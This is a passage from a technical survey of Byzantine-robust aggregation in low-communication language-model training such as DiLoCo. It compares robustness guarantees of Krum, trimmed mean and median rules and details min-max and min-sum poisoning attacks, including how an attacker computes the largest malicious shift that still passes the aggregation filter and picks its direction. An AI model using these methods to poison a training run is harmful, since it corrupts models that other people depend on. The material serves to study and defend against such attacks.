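Guerraoui and colleagues describe an older condition of the same form, under which a rule is safe if the variance-to-norm ratio stays below a threshold that depends on the rule, n and b. This threshold corresponds to 1/√κ. The older condition protects only the direction of the expected output, while the condition on √κ·s applies to the updates that workers actually sent in each round. The table shows both conditions for two malicious workers among ten.

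| Rule | κ | Safe if s is below | Safe if the variance-to-norm ratio is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2.67 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 7.11 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Geometric median | 7.11 | 0.38 | – |
| Krum (κ for the variant with one more neighbour) | 8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Best conceivable rule | 0.33 | 1.73 | – |

The last row comes from the lower bound on κ, b/(n − 2b), which is 2/6 for this pool. No rule can guarantee the direction for every set of honest updates once s exceeds 1.73.

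A small example shows why a better rule can't avoid this limit. Six honest workers send −0.1 and two send 1, so the honest average is 0.175 and s is 2.7. The two malicious workers also send −0.1. The aggregator therefore receives eight identical values that could be the whole honest group, so any rule with a finite κ must output −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Replacing −0.1 with a negative value closer to zero lowers s towards 1.73, and the attack still works.

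### What happens beyond the guarantee

An attack can still fail when the guarantee is lost, because the bound assumes that the rule makes its largest possible error and that this error points exactly against the honest average. The example above works only if two honest workers account for all the progress and the other six pull slightly the other way.

With ordinary random disagreement, the attacker usually needs a much larger ratio. Suppose the updates in the pool of ten are normally distributed and equally noisy in every coordinate. The best case for the attacker is a true gradient whose entries all have the same size. Even then, a shift of 0.31σ reverses the expected median only if the variance-to-norm ratio exceeds 3.2. The older condition stops guaranteeing the direction at 0.35, about a ninth of that. The margin is smaller for Krum. By the distance argument, Krum can select one of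 two identical malicious updates once s exceeds about 0.8, compared with 0.35 in the table.

Guerraoui and colleagues tested the same attacks under different amounts of noise. Eleven workers, five of them malicious, trained a model with 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites. The aggregator used minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − b updates with the smallest maximum distance between any two of them. The attacks were "A Little Is Enough" with z = 1.5 and inner-product manipulation with ε = 0.1. With batches of 50 examples, the model reached its minimum loss within 100 steps under either attack. The honest workers then added random noise to their gradients to protect the privacy of their data. This widened the spread without changing the expected gradient, and the rule protected training noticeably less well. With batches of 500, which reduce both the sampling noise and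 the privacy noise, the attacks again had no visible effect.

Ordinary training often fails the older condition even without privacy noise. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) measured the variance-to-norm ratio during the first 100 steps of training. Minimum-diameter averaging met its condition with one malicious worker at a batch size of 32, but failed with five even at 256. MultiKrum also failed at 256, and for five malicious workers among 18 it would need a ratio of only 0.08. These measurements cover single gradients, so they don't show what s is after hundreds of local steps.

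Reversal becomes easier as the model nears a minimum, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the sampling noise remains, which raises the variance-to-norm ratio. If an attack then pushes the model back uphill, the gradient grows again. As long as the spread doesn't grow with it, √κ·s eventually drops below 1 and the aggregate has to point the right way again. An attacker that relies on reversal alone can therefore keep the model from settling at a good solution, but it has much less power early in training, when the honest workers still agree on a strong common direction.

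## How do the min-max and min-sum attacks choose the largest shift that passes?

"A Little Is Enough" takes the size of its shift from a table for the normal distribution, and Xie and colleagues set ε by hand. Neither attack checks whether a larger shift would also have passed. An attacker who sees the honest updates can do better by calculating in every round the largest shift that still passes a chosen test.

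Fang, Cao and colleagues did this for Krum in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019). Their attacker shifts every parameter by the same amount against the honest direction. It starts from an upper limit computed from the distances between honest models and halves the shift until Krum selects the malicious model. With 20 malicious workers among 100, this raised the error rate of a neural network on MNIST from 11% to 77%. However, the attacker has to know that the aggregator uses Krum. It also stops at the first shift that passes, which may be little more than half of the largest that would pass.

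*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) addressed both problems in federated learning, in which data owners train a shared model without handing over their data. Two of its attacks, min-max and min-sum, work without knowledge of the aggregation rule.

### Two limits on distance

In both attacks, all malicious workers send the same update m + γp. Here m is the honest average, p is a direction that the attacker has fixed in advance, and γ is the strength of the shift. The attacker uses the largest γ that satisfies one of two conditions:

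- Min-max: max ‖m + γp − xᵢ‖ ≤ max ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖. The malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
- Min-sum: Σ ‖m + γp − xᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖². The squared distances from the malicious update to all the honest ones add up to no more than the largest such sum for an honest update.

Rules like Krum reject updates that lie outside the cluster of honest ones, so an update that meets either condition has a good chance of being accepted.

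In the earlier example with six honest values from 0.5 to 1.5, both conditions stop the attacker at 0.5. With a single parameter, the min-max attack can never leave the range of the honest values. With millions of parameters, the attacker can move outside that range in a direction in which the honest updates hardly differ.

The min-sum condition reduces to a comparison of distances from m. For any point, the sum of squared distances to the G honest updates equals G times the squared honest spread plus G times the squared distance from that point to m. The honest update furthest from m therefore has the largest sum, and for every direction p, the attacker reaches the limit when its own update is as far from m as that one.

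Min-sum sometimes allows a larger shift than min-max, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe min-sum as the stricter attack and write that min-max searches a much larger radius. For example, if seven honest workers send 0 and one sends 1, the average is 0.125. Min-max stops at 0, while min-sum goes to −0.75 because the single outlier sets min-sum's limit.

Later papers don't all use the same min-sum condition. *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the malicious sum with a sum over all pairs of honest updates. So does the formula in *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, although its description in words matches the original condition. With eight honest updates, the all-pairs version allows a shift of 3.9 spreads, while the original allows about one if the updates are equally far from their average. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient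 Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (2024) also tests a stealthier min-sum, which replaces the largest honest sum with the smallest. Two results for "min-sum" may therefore describe attacks of very different strength.

To find γ, the attacker starts with a large value and checks whether it meets the condition. The attacker lowers γ after a failure and raises it after a success, each time by half the previous amount, until the changes become negligible. Zheng and colleagues start at 50 and use a tolerance of 0.00001. The original paper's pseudocode has a minor error: the first change is a quarter of the starting value, so the search can never get below half of that value. Making the first change half the starting value fixes this. Min-sum doesn't need a search, since the distance from m to the furthest honest update gives γ directly.

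### Which way to push

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions for p:

- The inverse unit vector, −m/‖m‖, points straight against the honest average.
- The inverse sign vector has −1 for every parameter whose average is positive and +1 for every parameter whose average is negative.
- The inverse standard deviation has −σⱼ for each parameter j, so it pushes hardest where honest workers disagree most.

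The last of these is the direction of "A Little Is Enough" with the sign reversed. The vector of all the σⱼ is exactly as long as the honest spread, so min-sum moves every parameter by at least one standard deviation. For 10 malicious workers among 50, the formula in "A Little Is Enough" gives a shift of only 0.25 standard deviations, or 0.47 in the preprint's version of the formula. Min-sum, the newer attack, can go further because it only has to stay within the honest distances and doesn't have to control the median.

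The best direction depends on the task and the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared the three directions using versions of their attack tailored to each rule. On CIFAR-10 with MultiKrum, the inverse standard deviation reduced accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, the sign vector by 16.3 and the unit vector by 14.2. On MNIST with Krum, the sign vector reduced accuracy by 24.1 points, but the unit vector raised it by 4.7. The unit vector worked best under every rule on Purchase, a task that sorts shopping records into 100 classes.

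An attacker can find a good direction by simulating the attack on its own data. For a pool of 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr simulated 20 honest workers and 4 malicious ones. The direction that did the most damage in the simulation also did the most in the full pool.

Other papers use different default directions. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) uses the inverse standard deviation, while Zheng and colleagues call the unit vector the most common choice. *XFED* (2026) prefers the unit vector to the sign vector because the sign vector shifts every parameter by the same amount, regardless of how much each one matters to the model.

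### What the attacks did in experiments

The strongest attacker in these tests sees every honest gradient. A weaker one sees only what its own workers compute when they train honestly, and uses those results in the formulas in place of the honest updates.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10, split at random among 50 workers, 10 of them malicious. The workers trained AlexNet, an image network, and sent a gradient from 250 images at every step. The attacker saw all honest gradients but didn't know the aggregation rule. Min-max and min-sum used the inverse standard deviation as the direction of the shift. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

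| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss: A Little Is Enough | Loss: min-max | Loss: min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

Both attacks beat "A Little Is Enough" under all five aggregation rules. Hiding the honest gradients from the attacker made little difference: min-sum still lowered Krum's accuracy by 30.2 points, and min-max lowered the trimmed mean's by 38.7. When all workers draw on similar data, ten malicious workers evidently have enough samples of their own to estimate the distances between honest gradients. Knowing the aggregation rule helped more than seeing the gradients, at least against Krum, where the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 43.6 points to 9.9%, no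 better than guessing.

Results on other tasks varied widely. On Purchase, min-max reduced Krum's accuracy from 62.1% to 1.5%, but "A Little Is Enough" increased it by 15.8 points, perhaps because its small shift acted as useful noise. On MNIST, min-max reduced the median's accuracy by only 3.6 points, and min-sum reduced it by 2.2.

The oddest result came from FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each worker holds one person's writing. Min-max cut MultiKrum's accuracy from 86.6% to 7.1% but Krum's by only 0.1 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that when workers' data differ this much, the malicious gradient can be very far from the honest ones, so Krum easily discards it. The min-max limit is the distance between the two honest updates that are farthest apart, while Krum selects an update with close neighbours.

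The attacks were also much weaker when the aggregator picked only 10 of the 50 workers in each round. For the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost to min-max fell from 41.6 to 9.4 points, which the paper attributes to rounds with very few malicious workers. All workers take part in every DiLoCo round, so the results with full participation are more relevant in this respect. However, all of these tests used gradients from single batches rather than pseudo-gradients.

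### The attack as a reversed average

With the inverse unit vector, min-max and min-sum turn into a familiar attack. Zheng and colleagues rewrite the malicious update as

m − γ·m/‖m‖ = −λ·m, where λ = γ/‖m‖ − 1.

This is inner-product manipulation with λ in place of ε, and λ changes each round. Unlike ε, λ can be negative. When γ is less than the length of the honest average, λ lies between −1 and 0, and the malicious workers send a shortened copy of the honest average. This slows training slightly but still moves the model in the right direction. At λ = 0 the malicious workers send zeros, and they oppose the honest workers only when λ is positive. Zheng and colleagues saw λ vary between −1 and 2 in a test with longer local training, in which min-max did little damage.

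The largest λ that passes depends on how closely the honest updates agree. None of these papers gives a formula for it, but a short calculation gives one if all G honest updates have the same length L and every pair has the same cosine similarity c.

1. The squared length of the average is ‖m‖² = L²·(1 + (G − 1)c)/G.
2. The squared distance between any two honest updates is 2L²(1 − c).
3. By symmetry, every honest update differs from m by a vector perpendicular to m. The squared length of this vector is the squared honest spread, L² − ‖m‖² = L²(G − 1)(1 − c)/G. Dividing by ‖m‖² gives the squared spread-to-mean ratio, s² = (G − 1)(1 − c) / (1 + (G − 1)c).
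4. The malicious update moves along the line through m and zero, at right angles to all those differences. Its squared distance to every honest update is therefore spread² + γ².
5. Min-max sets this equal to 2L²(1 − c). Solving for γ gives γ/‖m‖ = √[(1 − c)(G + 1) / (1 + (G − 1)c)].
6. Min-sum puts the malicious update one spread from the average, so γ/‖m‖ = s.

In this symmetric case, λ is s − 1 for min-sum and s·√[(G + 1)/(G − 1)] − 1 for min-max. With eight honest workers, the min-max shift is 13% longer, and the difference approaches zero as the number of honest workers grows. The table gives the results for G = 8. The last column shows how much of the honest average remains when two malicious workers use min-max and the aggregator averages all ten updates.

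| Pairwise cosine c | s | λ, min-max | λ, min-sum | Honest average left after plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | −0.65 | −0.69 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.12 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1.53 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 1.93 | 1.18 | 0.93 | 56% |
| 0 | 2.65 | 2 | 1.65 | 40% |

At c = 0.5, min-max produces a zero update for any number of honest workers. Two honest updates are then 60 degrees apart, so the distance between them is L, which is also the distance from zero to each of them. If the angle is smaller, even a zero update breaks the min-max condition.

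Zeros only shorten a plain average, and neither attack can reverse it as long as c isn't negative, because λ stays below 4. Krum is more vulnerable. It scores each update by its distances to six neighbours, and under min-max all distances are equal except the one between the two malicious copies, which is zero. The copies get the lowest score, so Krum outputs −λ·m. At c = 0.5 the model doesn't move in that round, and at c = 0 the aggregate points opposite to the honest average and is twice as long.

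Shejwalkar and Houmansadr expect their distance conditions to also keep malicious and honest updates similar in length, but this fails for the unit vector. At c = 0.5 the malicious update has length zero, and at c = 0 it is 0.71 times as long as an honest one. The inverse standard deviation keeps the lengths more similar. If that direction is perpendicular to m, a shift of one spread gives the malicious update exactly the length L.

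### What the attacker can reverse without seeing the others

At c = 0, λ = 2 reverses the average honest update, and the harm depends on why the honest updates point in unrelated directions. If the cause is sampling noise, their average is mostly noise that failed to cancel, and reversing it destroys little progress. If the workers are learning from different data, the average still contains something from each of them, and reversing it does real harm.

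The table also assumes that the attacker sees the honest updates. Two malicious workers that know only their own results can apply the same formulas with G = 2. At c = 0.2 they would send −0.41 times their own average, but that average only partly overlaps with the honest one. The part that opposes the honest average is 0.28 times that average's length, compared with 0.73 for an attacker that sees everything. At c = 0 there is no overlap, so the attack no longer opposes the honest average. A lone malicious worker has no pair of results to measure, so γ is zero and it sends its honest result.

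Both attacks are also limited because they start afresh in every round. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises the attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, among others, for coordinating malicious workers only within a round. The reversed average changes direction whenever the honest average does, so successive pushes can partly cancel, whereas the inverse standard deviation always pushes the same way.

### Disagreement relative to what workers share

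The length L doesn't appear in the formulas for λ, so λ, like s, stays the same when all honest updates grow by the same factor. The attacker can then send a larger vector, but its influence relative to honest progress doesn't grow. That influence grows only when c falls, which means the honest workers disagree more relative to what they have in common.

When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr gave the workers increasingly different parts of MNIST and Purchase, all the attacks they tested did more damage. *Fabricated Flips* (2022) found the same general pattern for several attacks, including min-max. Min-max against Krum on FEMNIST is an exception, because the extreme disagreement there led the attacker to overshoot.

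Different data can change c, and the number of local steps may change it too. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) recommends that tests of attacks vary the synchronization regime as well as the data.

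## Do more local steps widen or narrow the honest spread?

More local steps widen the absolute spread of honest updates, because each worker has longer to follow its own data and noise. But the part that all updates share grows at least as fast as their differences, so the spread-to-mean ratio s usually falls. The attacker's influence over the direction of training depends on this ratio.

### How each part of an update grows

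Suppose that every worker takes H steps of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a learning rate η so small that the model barely changes within a round. All of worker i's gradients then belong to nearly the same model, and each is the sum of three vectors: the gradient ∇F of the honest workers' average loss F, a deviation δᵢ that comes from the worker's own data, and noise ξ from the random batch. The pseudo-gradient adds up all H gradients:

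Δᵢ ≈ η · (H·∇F + H·δᵢ + ξᵢ,₁ + … + ξᵢ,H).

- The shared part has length ηH‖∇F‖, because every step adds the same vector.
- The heterogeneity part also adds the same vector at every step, so its typical length is ηHζ.
- The noise is new at every step and partly cancels. Independent noise vectors are perpendicular on average, so their squared lengths add up to Hσ², and the typical length of the sum is only η√H·σ.

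The squared honest spread is therefore about η²(Hσ² + H²ζ²). Dividing by the squared length of the shared part gives

s² ≈ (σ²/H + ζ²) / ‖∇F‖².

For example, let the gradient have length 1, with σ = 10 and ζ = 0.5. The table gives all lengths in units of η.

| H | Shared part | Noise | Heterogeneity | Absolute spread | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 31.6 | 5 | 32.0 | 3.2 |
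| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 111.8 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 500 | 223.6 | 250 | 335.4 | 0.67 |

From H = 1 to H = 100, the absolute spread rises about elevenfold, while the relative spread s falls to a ninth of its initial value. Noise and heterogeneity contribute equally to the spread at H = σ²/ζ² = 400. Beyond that point, extra steps reduce s less and less, and it cannot fall below ζ/‖∇F‖ = 0.5.

The growth in absolute spread depends on keeping η fixed. If the operator divides η by H, the absolute spread falls as well. The ratio s doesn't depend on η as long as the approximation holds.

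Allouah and colleagues (2024) prove a bound of the same form without assuming that the model stays fixed. Let L be the smoothness constant, so moving the model a distance r changes a worker's gradient by at most L·r. If η is at most 1/(16LH) and the outer step is small enough, the expected squared spread is at most 3η²Hσ² + 18η²H²ζ². The proof tracks the average squared distance between two workers. Each step adds some new disagreement and can multiply the squared distance by up to 1 + 1/(H − 1). Over a round, these factors compound to at most e, about 2.72, so the bound scales with H in the same way, but with larger constants.

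Local steps lower s because each message averages over more data. A worker could get the same reduction in noise without local steps by computing a single gradient from H times as many examples. An operator comparing the security of two training schemes should therefore check how many examples go into each message as well as how often the workers synchronize.

### What a small pool sees

The formula for s uses the true gradient, but an aggregator has to use the average of the updates it receives, which still contains noise when there are few workers. With eight honest workers, the average's expected squared length is η²H²(‖∇F‖² + σ²/(8H)), so at H = 1 in the example the average is 3.7 units long, while the true gradient is 1 unit long. The observed s is therefore 2.5 rather than 10.

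The table shows the strength of the min-max attack, computed from the observed s with the symmetric formula from the previous section. The malicious workers send −λ times the honest average.

| H | Observed s, eight honest workers | Largest λ that passes min-max |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.64 | −0.27 |

At H = 1 the attacker can reverse the honest average and make it almost twice as long, but at H = 500 it can only send a shortened copy. An attacker that only pushes the model sideways keeps more of its power, because its shift is still about one spread long.

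### How far the attacker can steer over the same training

A message that covers 100 local steps moves the model further than one that covers a single step, so comparing the two schemes round by round can mislead. It is fairer to compare them over the same number of local steps. The table assumes that the attacker can shift the aggregate by one honest spread in every round, always in the same direction. It compares the total shift in units of η, and honest progress is 100 in both columns.

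| Source of the spread | 100 rounds with H = 1 | One round with H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | √100 × 10 = 100 |
| Heterogeneity only | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 |
| Both | 1,001 | 112 |

If workers synchronize at every step, the attacker can hide a shift in fresh noise 100 times, and those shifts add up in full. Much of the noise cancels when the steps are accumulated into one round, which leaves the attacker less to hide in. In general, noise-sized shifts can total Hησ over H synchronized rounds, but only √H·ησ in one accumulated round. For heterogeneity, the total is Hηζ either way, because the honest deviations it causes don't cancel over local steps.

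If sampling noise were the only source of disagreement among honest updates and the scaling held, an attacker could steer a DiLoCo run with H = 500 about 22 times (√500) less than a run that synchronizes at every step with the same batches and learning rate.

The full factor of √H requires a constant direction, as in "A Little Is Enough". With a reversed average, only the component along the true gradient adds up. The attacker still moves the model further with frequent synchronization. If Krum selected the min-max update every time, 100 synchronized rounds would push the model back by about 189 units along the true gradient, compared with about 13 for one accumulated round.

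Each accepted message matters more when H is large. In the example, a shift of one spread moves the model eleven times as far at H = 100 as at H = 1. At H = 1, an operator can also notice an attack after ten of a hundred rounds and remove the worker, whereas the accumulated update at H = 100 applies the whole shift at once.

### When the median can still be reversed

By the median theorem in *Fall of Empires*, an attacker with almost half of the pool can reverse the median if every entry of the expected gradient is smaller in size than its standard deviation divided by √(G − 1). After H local steps, the expected entry has grown by a factor of H and its noise by √H. For sampling noise alone, with σⱼ as the standard deviation of parameter j in a single gradient, the condition becomes

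|∇Fⱼ| < σⱼ / √(H·(G − 1)).

With 13 honest workers and σⱼ = 1, the attacker can reverse entries up to 0.29 at H = 1 but only up to 0.029 at H = 100. For normally distributed noise, the average limit is higher, at 1.67 for H = 1 and 0.17 for H = 100, but it also shrinks about tenfold. This version needs the same extra assumption as the original theorem to rule out rare, large outliers.

If the workers have different data and their expected entries have a standard deviation of ζⱼ across workers, the numerator of this limit becomes √(σⱼ² + Hζⱼ²), so the limit never falls below ζⱼ/√(G − 1). The theorem assumes that all honest gradients have the same expected value, but the last step of its proof also holds when the workers' data differ.

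Even under the most favorable conditions, two malicious workers among ten can only reverse the median if the variance-to-norm ratio is above 3.2. In the example, the ratio starts at 10 and drops to about 3.2 after ten local steps, so this attack cannot reverse the median in rounds longer than that.

A guarantee against every possible attack requires more local steps. The trimmed mean is certain to keep the right direction in this pool when s is below 0.61, and the simple formula predicts that s falls to that level at about H = 800. The coordinate-wise median needs s below 0.38 and Krum needs it below 0.35, but s stays above 0.5 at every H, so neither rule gets the guarantee.

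### Two theorems that seem to disagree

Data and Diggavi (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data*, proved that local SGD can withstand malicious workers, but with a remaining error that grows as Hσ² + Hζ², where H is the number of local steps. The 2024 theorem by Allouah and colleagues has a remaining error of κ(σ²/H + ζ²), where κ is the aggregation rule's robustness coefficient. Each extra local step therefore worsens the first bound and improves the second.

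In the algorithm that Data and Diggavi analyse, the aggregator divides each pseudo-gradient by the learning rate to recover the sum of H gradients. It then applies a filter that looks for directions in which the sums vary suspiciously much. With η = 1/(8HL), and σ² as the noise of a batch gradient, they bound the average squared gradient over T local steps by

(16HL/T) · (F(x₀) − F*) + (9/2) · (3Υ²/H + 11Hσ² + 36Hζ²).

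Here F(x₀) − F* is the gap between the initial loss and its minimum. The term Υ² comes from the filter's error and grows as H², so after division by H it also contributes an error proportional to H.

The theorem from 2024 covers any rule with a known κ. Let T now be the number of rounds, α the outer step size and Δ₀ an upper bound on the initial loss gap. The theorem requires η ≤ 1/(16LH) and ηα ≤ 1/(36LH). If all n workers take part in every round, the average squared gradient at the start of a round is at most the sum of these four terms:

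| Term | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 5Δ₀ / (THηα) | The distance still to go from the initial model |
| 20Lηα·σ² / n | Noise left in the average |
| (10/3)·η²L²(H − 1)·σ² + (40/3)·η²L²H(H − 1)·ζ² | Drift, because workers compute gradients at their own models |
| 165κ·(σ²/H + 6ζ²) | Malicious workers |

If the aggregator samples only some of the workers each round, the second term also gains a multiple of ζ². The drift terms are zero at H = 1, and for larger H the limit on η keeps them below 0.014σ²/H + 0.053ζ². With the smaller learning rates that the paper recommends for long training, the first three terms go to zero as T grows. Only the last term remains, and more local steps reduce the part of it that comes from noise.

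### Why the bounds point in opposite directions

The disagreement comes from two steps in the proofs, not from the learning rate, which both theorems let shrink in proportion to 1/H. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020), an earlier version of the Data–Diggavi paper, gives that paper's version of both steps.

In one step of their proof, Data and Diggavi bound the variance of the noise in a sum of H gradients by H²σ², the value it would have if the noise were the same in every batch. Allouah and colleagues account for the noise being new in each batch, so their bound on the spread contains Hσ² instead.

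The other step concerns what the error of a round has to be weighed against. An aggregation error e, measured in gradient units, can cancel progress of up to ‖∇F‖·‖e‖. A proof splits this product into a part that honest progress covers and a remainder:

- Against the progress of a single step: ‖∇F‖·‖e‖ ≤ ‖∇F‖²/4 + ‖e‖².
- Against the progress of H steps: ‖∇F‖·‖e‖ ≤ H‖∇F‖²/4 + ‖e‖²/H.

Data and Diggavi compare the error of the whole round with the progress of its last step alone, which leaves a remainder H times larger. Averaging over the H steps of a round then gives the two results, without constants:

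| | Data and Diggavi | Allouah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error from noise | H²σ² | Hσ² |
| Squared error from heterogeneity | H²ζ² | H²ζ² |
| Divisor | H | H² |
| Remaining error | Hσ² + Hζ² | σ²/H + ζ² |

The theorems therefore don't contradict each other. Both give upper bounds, and the actual error can be small even when its upper bound is large. The older bound includes the terms 11Hσ² and 36Hζ² even with no malicious workers, which suggests that it is loose.

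The theorem is also of little use for a pool the size of DiLoCo's. Its noise term contains the number of parameters divided by the number of workers, which is about 19 million for 150 million parameters and eight workers. It also holds only with a certain probability, which drops to zero by the second round for eight workers, one of them malicious. Data and Diggavi were considering federated learning with thousands of participants, where the failure probability can be tiny.

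A lower bound supports the newer result. Allouah and colleagues cite earlier work by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi for the claim that no algorithm of this kind can push the error below the order of (b/n)·(σ²/H + ζ²). For the trimmed mean, κ is of the order of b/n when well under half of the workers are malicious, so the upper and lower bounds match up to constants. However, the original proof for the noise part doesn't include local steps, and the 2024 paper says the extension is easy but doesn't carry it out.

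That noise part also applies only to algorithms that ignore which worker sent which message. Workers that average their own gradients over many rounds can reduce their noise without local steps. This is often impractical in federated learning, where a phone may take part only a few times, but a DiLoCo worker takes part in every round. So the theorem shows an advantage over simple synchronized SGD but doesn't show one over the best synchronized defence.

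The constants are also large enough to matter in practice. In the example with H = 100 and the trimmed mean for two malicious workers among ten, κ is 2.67 and the last term is 165 · 2.67 · (1 + 1.5) ≈ 1,100, although the squared gradient is only 1. The bound is therefore useful for predicting how the damage changes with H, but too large to certify a particular run. The same paper's accuracy experiments, described in a later section, test that prediction.

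### When the learning rate doesn't shrink with H

At H = 500, the 2024 theorem requires a learning rate of at most 1/(8,000L). The 500 steps together then move the model no further than one ordinary step of size 1/(16L). The limit on ηα also keeps the first term of the bound at or above 180LΔ₀/T for any H. In this regime, local steps act mostly as a larger batch, whereas an operator who wants to cut communication usually hopes that each round will also make more progress.

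Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* that earlier analyses limit η to about 1/(LH), while the best known convergence rate sometimes requires a value near 1/L. Their analysis allows η = 1/(4L) at any H, provided the outer learning rate is at most 1. It assumes a convex loss, identically distributed data and no malicious workers.

Its bound on the final loss contains a drift term proportional to Lη²σ²H. This term falls as 1/H if η shrinks as 1/H, but grows in proportion to H if η stays fixed. The small-step argument is therefore not enough to determine whether s grows with H at large learning rates, though the bound doesn't prove that it does.

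### When curvature pulls workers together or apart

With larger steps, the shape of the loss starts to affect the spread. Let q be the curvature in some direction, the rate at which the gradient changes along it. On a quadratic loss, each step multiplies the distance between two workers in that direction by 1 − ηq, before new noise is added. Khaled and colleagues use (1 − ηq)^H to describe how far the average model moves in a round.

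If q is positive and ηq is below 1, the workers move closer together. After roughly 1/(ηq) steps, they are near the minimum in that direction. Further steps add almost no shared progress, and the noise settles at a constant level, so s stops falling there.

If q is negative, the workers are on a ridge and small differences grow. With ηq = −0.01, the accumulated noise in this direction is 1.8 times its usual √H value after 100 steps and 46 times after 500. If the shared gradient is zero along the ridge, the workers roll off on different sides and their average gains nothing. The absolute spread and s can then both rise with H. The condition η ≤ 1/(16LH) prevents this, because curvature can then multiply the distance between two workers by no more than about 1.07 over a round.

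### When workers use AdamW or Muon

Both theorems assume SGD, but DiLoCo's workers use AdamW. AdamW divides a running average of each parameter's gradients by their recent typical size, so parameters with small gradients change about as much per step as the others. This can change s even if the data and the gradients stay the same.

For example, suppose one parameter has a gradient of 1 with noise of 1, and 99 others have gradients of 0.001 with noise of 0.01. With SGD, s for one step is about 1, because the first parameter dominates. If every parameter is rescaled to the same typical size, s rises to about 8, because the other 99, which are noisier relative to their gradients, now each count as much as the first. If the noise stays independent and the scaling factors stay fixed, s still falls as 1/√H from this higher value.

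Each worker computes its scaling factors from its own gradients, though, so two workers can turn the same shared gradient into different steps. If this difference persists, it accumulates over local steps the way data heterogeneity does, even when all workers draw on the same data.

Muon, another optimizer, rescales each weight matrix's update so that its main directions are about equal in size. It can also amplify weak directions dominated by noise, so the SGD formula doesn't directly apply. The measured cosines between workers' updates, covered next, are better evidence for both optimizers.

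### When workers hold very different data

If ζ is larger than the length of the shared gradient ∇F, s stays above 1 for every H. This can happen even when the data differ only moderately, because ∇F shrinks as training approaches a minimum while the workers' individual gradients still point in different directions. Extra local steps then lengthen the honest updates without making them agree any better.

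With a large learning rate, each worker may also get close to the best model for its own data before the round ends. Its update then depends on where that model lies, and the gradients at the start of the round no longer predict the spread.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* reports that when workers' data differ, existing rules can fail under very simple attacks, and sometimes without any attack.

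## How far apart are honest updates in low-communication language-model training?

Honest workers' updates are nearly perpendicular. In two papers from 2025, the average cosine between two workers' pseudo-gradients ranges from about 0.3 to −0.1, although the workers train on similar data. An attacker's update can therefore differ a lot from the honest ones without standing out. How much it can differ depends on the number of workers, and many of the measurements come from runs with only two.

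### The measured cosines

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, changed DiLoCo so that workers synchronize one group of layers at a time, with each group still taking H local steps between synchronizations. They found that the cosine between workers' updates starts near 0.1, stays near 0 for most of training and ends near −0.1, and that it is lower for larger models. At every model size, the cosine is clearly higher in the first transformer layer than in the others, so a single value for the whole model doesn't show how layers differ.

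Khaled and colleagues measured a higher cosine for a model with 150 million parameters. It averaged 0.30 with two workers and 0.10 with 16, over the middle half of training.

| | Streaming DiLoCo | Khaled and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 35 million to 4 billion parameters | 150 million, with further curves for 400 million and 1 billion |
| Workers | 2 | 2 to 16 |
| Local steps (H) | 30 or 100 | 50 or 500 |
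| Data | C4 web text, one part per worker | C4 web text, divided at random |
| Inner optimizer | Adam | AdamW |
| Outer optimizer | Nesterov momentum, learning rate 0.4 | Momentum-based, including Nesterov with learning rate 0.7 |
| Cosine | 0.1, then 0, then −0.1 | 0.30 with 2 workers, 0.10 with 16 |

The values of H come from each paper's main runs, because neither paper states the H used for its cosine plots. The worker count of two in the first column is also the paper's default, not a number given with the plot. Neither paper plots the cosine against H. Neither gives the lengths of the updates, so these measurements determine the spread-to-mean ratio s but not the absolute spread.

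### Why the two-worker results may differ

With two workers, one paper reports a cosine similarity of 0.30 between their updates, while the other reports a value near 0 for most of training. Neither paper explains the difference, but it could come from using different values of H, the number of local steps between synchronizations.

The cosine c is the fraction of an update's squared length that comes from the shared part, so c/(1 − c) is the ratio of the shared part's squared length to the noise's. If sampling noise is the only source of disagreement, this ratio grows in proportion to H. A cosine of 0.30 at H = 500 would then correspond to 0.04 at H = 50 and 0.025 at H = 30, both of which would look close to zero on a plot.

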